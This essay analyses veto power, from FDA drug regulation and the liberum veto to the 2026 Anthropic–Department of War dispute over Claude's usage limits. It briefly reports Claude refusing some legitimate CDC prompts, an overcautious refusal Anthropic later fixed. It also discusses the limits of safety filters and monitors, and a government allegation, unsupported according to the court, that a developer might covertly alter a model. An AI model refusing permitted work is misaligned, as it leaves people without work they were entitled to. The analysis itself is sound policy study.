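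In the agency's most famous success, its medical officer Frances Kelsey blocked thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, because the evidence for its safety was inadequate. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* recounts that President Kennedy gave her a medal. But her veto covered only sales. Doctors had already given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug, and ten babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy were born with deformities.

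Unequal blame can make a regulator too strict even if it judges every risk correctly. Suppose a good proposal is worth 10 to society, a bad one costs 30, and $p$ is the chance that a proposal is good. Approval is worthwhile on average if $10p > 30(1-p)$, which means $p$ above 75 per cent. Now suppose the regulator takes the full blame for harm but gets only a fifth of the credit for benefits. It then approves only if

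$$2p > 30(1-p)$$

which means $p$ above about 94 per cent. It refuses every proposal with a chance between 75 and 94 per cent of being good, although society would gain from approving them.

Blame can also push veto holders toward approval. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, so they could blame the agency for the delay. People who would benefit from a withheld AI model are less likely to know it. For example, a hospital that loses its records through a software flaw will probably never learn that a withheld model would have found the flaw.

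### What the 1962 drug law cost

Until 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a drug, and could do so only if the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that a drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over tests on patients. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examined whether consumers had gained from these changes.

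He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drug compounds depended on the size of the market and the number of compounds already available. Based on that estimate, companies would have been expected to introduce about 41 a year after 1962, but they introduced about 16. Slightly more new compounds came onto the market in the United States than in Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many did in 1966–71.

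Peltzman found that few of the missing drugs were useless. He estimated that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962, partly because such drugs soon lost sales. He concluded that the law had cut good and bad drugs alike, much as an arbitrary quota would. By Seidman's summary, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and lost $350–450 million from having fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

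Some of his own evidence is less clear. He counted the drugs that the American Medical Association had evaluated as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper drug. They made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. That suggests the FDA did screen out some poor drugs, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Seidman reports that policy officials gave Peltzman's work an "exceedingly chilly reception". The 5 to 10 per cent figure leaves out drug safety, which is a serious limitation. Peltzman separately estimated how occasional disasters like thalidomide compare with delays to major medical advances, but Seidman calls this estimate highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented. The number of new compounds had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman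 attributes that fall to market conditions, but his model rests on only 15 years of data. The case that the law reduced the supply of new drugs is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the case that it left patients worse off overall.

Peltzman also found signs of excessive caution outside government. New drugs from 1960–62 made up about 6 per cent of hospital sales in their categories in their first year, compared with 14 per cent of sales elsewhere. Three years later, hospitals had nearly caught up. He suggested that large institutions feared the publicity from a single mistake affecting many patients, but admitted that their committees might have been slow.

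### Deadlines and safety

In the following decades, critics of the FDA complained more about its slowness than its refusals. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had twelve months (later ten) to decide on most drugs and six months for the most urgent. If it missed too many deadlines, it could lose the fees that paid for its reviewers.

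*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals bunched up just before review deadlines. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Among 337 drugs followed after approval, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs.

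They think the agency responded to the penalty that would come sooner. It would lose fees quickly and with certainty, while the damage to its reputation from a bad approval might take years to appear. It could also have met a deadline by refusing the drug, which they thought was much less risky for its reputation. But the companies that paid the fees and the patients' groups that had pressed for deadlines wanted approvals.

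The link between deadlines and safety is disputed. The FDA found errors in an earlier version of the research, and Carpenter published corrected figures in 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, these showed severe safety problems in 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2012 results with cleaned data and more control variables, and found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had an interest in the answer, as did Carpenter, who was defending his own work.

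A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, supports part of Carpenter's finding. It covered 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, and those approved near a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of others. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had problems at less than half the rate of those with longer reviews, so speed alone doesn't seem to be dangerous. Perhaps reviewers approve the straightforward drugs quickly and are still arguing about the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives, in which case those drugs might have caused more trouble even without a deadline. Most of the problems were also less serious than a withdrawal. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports three withdrawals among 123 safety events.

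Faster approval also saves lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee system saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000.

A single drug could overturn that comparison. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of those patients died, each losing about 16 years of life, the total loss was more than 600,000 years. The FDA disputed the estimate, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. Still, one rare mistake may outweigh years of benefit from faster decisions, so a regulator that seems overcautious in most cases isn't necessarily wrong.

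### Why some vetoes go unused

A veto holder may come to serve the party it is supposed to restrain. Economists call this capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them, because each company has far more at stake than any one customer. Even without bribery, officials who work with a company's engineers every week may come to share their views.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an unsafe aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if it wasn't fixed. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing prepared a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then kept the plane grounded for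 20 months. Critics blamed the delay in grounding it on regulatory capture, partly because the FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. The FAA may also have believed that the fix would come in time.

A veto can also be weakened when its holder depends on the proposer. KFF Health News reported that company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews in 2008, and Harvard Magazine says opponents of the fee system had warned of a conflict of interest. Companies couldn't withhold fees over a decision they disliked, but they could oppose renewal of the system, which Congress must reauthorise every five years. A veto holder can also depend on the proposer for information, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does.

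A refusal may also simply cost the holder too much. Return to the regulator that gives full weight to benefits and harms, and suppose that each refusal costs it 6 in lawsuits and lost political support. On average, a proposal does harm of $30 - 40p$, so the regulator blocks only if

$$30 - 40p > 6$$

which means $p$ below 60 per cent. It lets through proposals with a chance between 60 and 75 per cent of being good, even though they do harm on average.

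All-or-nothing vetoes are especially disruptive to use. In March 2018 President Trump threatened to veto a $1.3 trillion spending bill, then signed it within hours. A veto would have shut down much of the government that night.

These pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different proposals. A regulator could easily be too strict with a small AI developer that can't afford a lawsuit and too lenient with a large one whose models the government itself uses.

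### How many veto holders?

Suppose 70 per cent of proposals are good and worth 10 each, and the other 30 per cent are bad and cost 30 each. Approving everything yields an average of −2 per proposal. Now suppose any veto holder wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good proposals and misses 20 per cent of bad ones. If $n$ holders judge independently and any one of them can block, the average value is

$$V(n) = 7 \times 0.9^n - 9 \times 0.2^n$$

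| Veto holders | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −2 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 4% | 5.31 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% | 5.03 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 4.13 |
| 10 | 35% | almost none | 2.44 |

One veto holder improves results a lot, and a second improves them further. A third has few bad proposals left to block but still blocks a tenth of the good ones, and five holders do worse than one.

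The best number of veto holders depends on how much harm a bad proposal would do. If the harm were 300 instead of 30, four holders would be best. Someone who fears a catastrophe from frontier models can therefore reasonably want more veto holders than someone who fears ordinary accidents.

These figures assume that the holders make mistakes independently. If they always reached the same verdict, ten holders would yield 4.5, the same as one. Shared errors would therefore reduce both the benefit of having two holders and the harm of having ten.

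The result also depends on which errors the holders share. If they all rely on the developer's tests, and so miss the same bad proposals, but object to good ones for unrelated reasons, two holders yield 3.87. This is worse than one holder, because the second adds wrongful refusals and catches nothing new. If they share their wrongful refusals but miss different dangers, two holders yield 5.94. Several AI regulators might well resemble the first case, with one checking privacy and another competition while both trust the developer's safety results. A second veto is worth much more if its holder runs its own tests.

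The number of objections needed for a block also matters. If three independent holders can block only when at least two object, the average value is 5.87, higher than in any row of the table. Anyone planning to make large AI computations depend on several parties' approval also has to choose how many objections are enough to block one.

### The Polish liberum veto

In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the *liberum veto* let any deputy end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had already passed. Władysław Siciński is traditionally said to have been the first deputy to do so, in 1652, when he refused to let a session continue past its time limit.

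The rule protected nobles against the king and against each other, but it also made obstruction cheap. To pass a law, its supporters had to satisfy every deputy, while to stop one, an opponent had to bribe only one of them. If each of 100 deputies has a 1 per cent chance of taking a bribe, the chance that at least one will is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Foreign powers and rival magnates paid deputies to break up sessions. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. Russia and Prussia agreed to protect the veto because it kept their neighbour weak. Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary association whose parliament decided by majority vote. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

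The veto wasn't the only cause of Poland's collapse, since its neighbours were stronger and its magnates often put their own interests first. But Poland's experience shows that having several veto holders can protect against capture by a proposer while making capture easier for someone who wants to block proposals. An AI developer would have to win over every veto holder to release a dangerous model, while a competitor could delay a safe one by winning over any one of them.

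### Veto players and the status quo

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

Suppose that, on the scale of permissiveness from the previous section, the default is 3 and the developer wants 8. A veto holder whose favourite is 5 accepts anything from 3 to 7, so the developer gets 7. If a second veto holder's favourite is 2, it accepts only 1 to 3, so 3 is the only outcome both accept. Any default between 2 and 5 would likewise stay in place.

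A third veto holder at 4 changes nothing, because the other two already block every move it would block. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Counting vetoes can therefore be misleading, since ten agencies with the same views may constrain a developer less than two that disagree.

Tsebelis tested the theory on labour laws in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. Such stability in the law could be useful if the existing rules for AI were good and developers were trying to weaken them. It would be dangerous if new models made those rules obsolete and the veto holders couldn't agree on better ones.

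### The anticommons

The legal scholar Michael Heller described in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) how people underuse a resource when too many of them can exclude others from it. This is the opposite of a commons, which people overuse because too many have access. Heller's main example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to sell a shop, lease it, collect its rent and decide its use, and a tenant needed them all to agree.

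James Buchanan and Yong Yoon modelled this in 2000 with a car park where drivers must buy a ticket from every party that can exclude them. Suppose $120 - P$ drivers use it if all the tickets together cost $P$. If $n$ parties each set a price to maximise their own revenue, each charges

$$\frac{120}{n+1}$$

One seller charges 60 and serves 60 drivers, earning 3,600. Two sellers charge 40 each, so each driver pays 80, only 40 drivers come, and total revenue falls to 3,200. With nine sellers, each driver pays 108, only 12 come, and total revenue falls to 1,296. Each seller ignores the revenue the others lose when it raises its price, so even the sellers are worse off as a group.

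Regulators don't usually sell their consent, but they can attach conditions to it. If each of five agencies demands one more test without considering what the others demand, a developer might drop a model that all five want released.

How often this happens is uncertain, because people find ways around other people's rights. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that overlapping patents could hold back medical research. When John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biomedical researchers in 2005, none had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent, and only about 1 per cent reported a delay. Few regularly checked for patents. A company can't so easily ignore a requirement to get a regulator's written approval.

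### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten developers can each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65 per cent. Even if all ten are careful and well-intentioned, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one.

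The curse also works in reverse. If ten parties can each stop a good release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one stops it is again 65 per cent, and the most pessimistic party determines the outcome. Both problems can occur together, since ten regulators could block one developer's useful model while another developer they cannot block releases a dangerous one.

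Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to the others' judgements before acting alone. A veto holder can reason that its objection makes a difference only if everyone else approves. In the error example, if one other holder has approved a proposal and the veto holder objects, the chance that the proposal is good is 57 per cent. Approval is worthwhile only at 75 per cent, so blocking is better. If two others have approved, the chance is 86 per cent, and letting the proposal through is probably better. This is why adding a third holder that always acts on its own objection lowers the average value.

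A veto holder who defers to the others takes a risk if they have all relied on the same misleading tests, because their approval is then much weaker evidence. Their approval would be useless as evidence if each of them gave it in the hope that someone else had checked. Veto holders would do better to share their evidence before any of them decides.

### Preventing and initiating action at the Security Council

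In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of a voter's power to prevent action and its power to initiate action. The two can differ widely, as they do in the United Nations Security Council, where a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no permanent member voting against. Calculating the measures for the Council involves treating each member as voting yes or no, which leaves out abstentions.

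A coalition here means the set of members voting yes. A winning one must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members, and there are

$$\sum_{k=4}^{10} \binom{10}{k} = 848$$

of these. The other 31,920 possible coalitions lose.

Power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left. A permanent member belongs to all 848 winning coalitions, and each would lose without it, so its score is $848/848 = 1$. Power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined. A permanent member scores $848/31{,}920$, or about 0.027. An elected member scores about 0.1 for preventing action and 0.003 for initiating it.

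If the Council dropped the vetoes but still required nine votes, every member would score about 0.30 for preventing action and 0.13 for initiating it. A permanent member's score for initiating action would be roughly five times what it is now, because the other four could no longer veto. Coleman's measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for countries with alliances, so they are better for describing the voting rule than for predicting results.

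A dispute over aid to Syria in July 2023 fits the pattern. The Security Council's permission for UN convoys to cross from Turkey into north-west Syria without the Syrian government's consent was about to expire. Thirteen members voted to renew it for nine months, but Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia then proposed a six-month version, which only Russia and China voted for. The permission lapsed, and the UN had to negotiate with the Syrian government to use the main crossing again.

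## Can a developer veto what its customers do with a model?

A developer can forbid certain uses of its model in a contract, but it may be unable to see or stop them once a customer runs the model on its own systems. Anthropic was in this position in 2026, when it refused to let the US military use its model Claude for two purposes. The military could turn to suppliers with looser terms, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented either use.

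### Two prohibitions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision.

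The department didn't treat these limits as a danger at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address.

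Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the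 restrictions.

Those threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second implied that it was too important to lose. Carrying out the second would also have replaced Anthropic's veto with a positive right for the government.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then wrote that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But he said the company would keep serving the department for up to six months.

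The department made two designations under separate laws and notified Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What Anthropic could actually stop

Hegseth's phrase greatly overstated Anthropic's power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the department were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't access the scores.

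So if an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak or from the department. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model.

A prohibition like this fails two of the conditions for preventing harm, because the veto holder cannot recognise a violation or block it in time. It therefore works only if the customer is willing to obey. It may still have some effect, since government lawyers and contractors read contracts, and an official who wants to break one has to persuade or bypass them. The department was determined to remove the two prohibitions, which suggests that it expected to be bound by them.

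Michael thought Anthropic wanted more than a contract term. In a memo of 2 March, he wrote that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

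Even so, Michael identified a real problem with exceptions. A commander can plan around a fixed ban because it's known in advance. If the company can lift the ban on request, a commander in the middle of an attack may have to wait for someone there to answer the phone, and the ban stays in force until they agree to lift it. The offer to make exceptions therefore made the ban less strict, but it also made Anthropic look more like a participant in military decisions. Writing the exceptions into the contract would have avoided this.

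He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But he didn't identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it.

### Refusals, filters and declined work

A developer can limit customers by other means, and these work quite differently from a clause in a contract.

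- It can train the model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A trained refusal works even when the developer can't see the request, but it can block legitimate work, and the model may be unable to tell what a request is for.
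- It can run separate filters that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The commercial version of Claude has these. The monitor on Claude Gov could only record scores.
- It can decline to fine-tune a model for a particular purpose. This withholds the developer's own labour, and the customer remains free to use the existing model or ask someone else to adapt it. To overcome such a refusal, a government would need a positive right to the developer's work.

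The department controlled which models it installed, so it could avoid versions that refused its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before deployment, using prompts that resembled real tasks. If Anthropic had trained a new version to refuse targeting requests, the department would probably have found out during testing and could have kept the old version.

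The government eventually based its case instead on the risk that Anthropic would secretly change Claude. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had interfered with a model or planned to.

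A developer that wants an effective veto has to weigh it against its customers' ability to rely on the model. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off when the department broke the rules, its prohibitions would have been much stronger. But Anthropic could then also have switched Claude off during a permitted operation, perhaps by mistake, and the department would have had good reason to worry about depending on it.

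### Two laws and two rulings

The two lawsuits produced opposite results within a month.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decided by | one judge | three judges, 2–1 |
| Can open limits on use be a supply chain risk? | no | yes |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | yes | no |
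| Did skipped procedures matter? | yes | no |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | designation upheld |

Congress passed the law behind the California case after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, as Lawfare recounts. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the law was aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and a company that openly refuses to permit a use is not acting covertly.

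She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law permits a designation only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that the department had considered any. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael was also negotiating the contract, and department rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

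Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She thought a genuine fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with the insults in the public announcements, Michael's continued pursuit of a contract, and the government's interest in Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had breached the separation of powers, and she left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

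The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a court interfering with how the military gets AI during a war.

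At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to think AI's unpredictability could itself justify the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". This is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because every other supplier's model is also a black box. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than its competitors'.

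Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he held that Secretary Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology and hadn't exceeded his authority under the law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

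Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The one before the D.C. Circuit covers anyone who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, not only adversaries. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's later petition, which quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic's good intentions don't help it.

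The majority was right that a commander who can't use a capability is in the same position whatever the supplier's motive. But sabotage is dangerous largely because the victim doesn't expect it. The department knew about Anthropic's terms for two years, and it could have refused to sign them or bought another model for the forbidden tasks. The majority's reading also seems to cover any software licence that restricts how a customer uses a product. Anthropic argued similarly in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

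Lin and the D.C. majority also disagreed about whether the same events showed that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and different wording can't explain that part of the conflict.

### What the designation still forbids

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by then.

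In the meantime, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. The National Law Review advises defence contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement despite the permanent injunction in California. It also warns that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

The formal designations are much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. The government conceded that no law let him ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department also gave assurances in the California case that contractors under the designation could still use Claude for work unrelated to Hegseth's department, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

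### Should the supplier or the government decide?

The department's best argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the public has no such control over Anthropic's managers. Commanders are also responsible for the results of an operation and know facts about it that a supplier doesn't. If every supplier set its own limits, what a soldier could lawfully do might depend on which company had won the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief on the government's side.

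Anthropic can reply that refusing to supply a product for one purpose is much less than commanding an army. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he described the two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The military could still pursue either use with another company's model. Anthropic also knew more than the department about how Claude fails, and a company that sells a product for a task it considers unsafe may share the blame for the result.

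A second reply is that a promise to keep uses "lawful" may permit more in a few years than it does now, even if Congress never votes on the matter. American agencies can buy some personal data about Americans without a warrant. Combining millions of such records into profiles used to take too many people, but an AI model could make it practical. Human control over autonomous weapons also rests largely on the department's own policy, which it can change without asking Congress.

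The democratic argument applies more strongly to surveillance than to weapons. Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude wasn't reliable enough, which the department could test and Anthropic could drop if a later model performed better. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly, because it was a judgement about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to make that judgement, but the officials who wanted unrestricted use were in the executive branch, and Congress hadn't settled the question.

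The department's case is also weaker because it could have switched to another supplier. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on its classified networks until early 2026, so losing it suddenly could have been disruptive, but Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The department could have accepted that offer without trying to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic, so the designation is hard to defend as a way of protecting democratic control.

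### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. The published terms let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added in early March that, consistent with applicable law, the department wouldn't intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

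Unlike Anthropic's similar-sounding terms, these are tied to existing law and policy. OpenAI's clause on weapons prohibited only what some other rule already did, whereas Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare whether or not it was lawful. OpenAI's clause still had some value, because OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen it.

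OpenAI relied more on technology. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters, and involve its staff with security clearances. On paper, this gave OpenAI far more ability to notice and block a forbidden use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The department therefore accepted a supplier with more technical control over its model, even though it had accused Anthropic of wanting that kind of power. It may have cared more about who had the final say in the contract.

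In a leaked internal memo quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticising a rival that had just taken his company's place, but there are good reasons to doubt such filters. A filter can process a request to rank a list of targets, but it may not be able to determine whether a person will check the list before anyone fires, or whether a set of phone records belongs to Americans.

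Other suppliers reportedly accepted less control. Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. Google's classified agreement, which became public in April, reportedly described domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as unintended uses, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. It also reportedly required Google to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If so, the government gained a right to Google's help as well as freedom from its veto.

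### Did the refusal prevent anything?

The refusal may have stopped the department from using Claude for the two purposes, but nobody outside the government can confirm this. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used its model, and many of the relevant records are presumably classified. The department said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the prohibitions prevented nothing, and the department could have accepted them with little effect on its work.

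There is better evidence that Anthropic's customers could find substitutes. Hegseth had said that other vendors were available, and OpenAI's agreement followed almost immediately. One of Anthropic's commercial partners, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. This shows how quickly a customer can switch, although the work did not involve weapons or surveillance. There is no public evidence that any other supplier's model has since been used for either of the forbidden purposes.

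When a customer has several suppliers, the least restrictive one largely determines what the customer can do, much as the most optimistic developer determines whether a dangerous model gets released. Anthropic's refusal could have delayed a forbidden use or made it more expensive. The refusal might have done more if Anthropic's model had been clearly better at the task than any other supplier's, or if all the main suppliers had refused together.

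The refusal may also have influenced the terms that replaced Anthropic's. OpenAI publicly adopted similar limits and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. It might not have done so if Anthropic hadn't made the issue so prominent. But OpenAI's own staff and customers were also pressing it, so it's hard to say how much Anthropic's refusal mattered.

The punishment could easily have the opposite effect on other companies. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement of the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that expects to lose billions for insisting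 on a prohibition will probably leave it out of the contract, so the government will have no prohibition to override.

In April, the month after the designations, White House officials were still discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use the model. Other suppliers couldn't easily replace Mythos, so Anthropic probably had more bargaining power over it than it ever had over Claude Gov. The terms of the agency's access aren't public.

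## What have government vetoes over frontier models done?

In 2026 the United States government took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks, held back the general release of an OpenAI model for 12 days, and reportedly resisted wider access to a third Anthropic model. Congress had not passed a law giving the government a veto over AI. The blocks led to a tighter safeguard on one model, but there is no public evidence that they prevented an attack.

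### Wider access to Mythos

Anthropic itself chose in April to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. That spring, the White House reportedly objected when the company wanted to let more organisations use the model. No order or statute behind the objection has become public, so it was probably an informal request. The obvious danger was that each extra user would create another chance for someone to misuse or steal the model.

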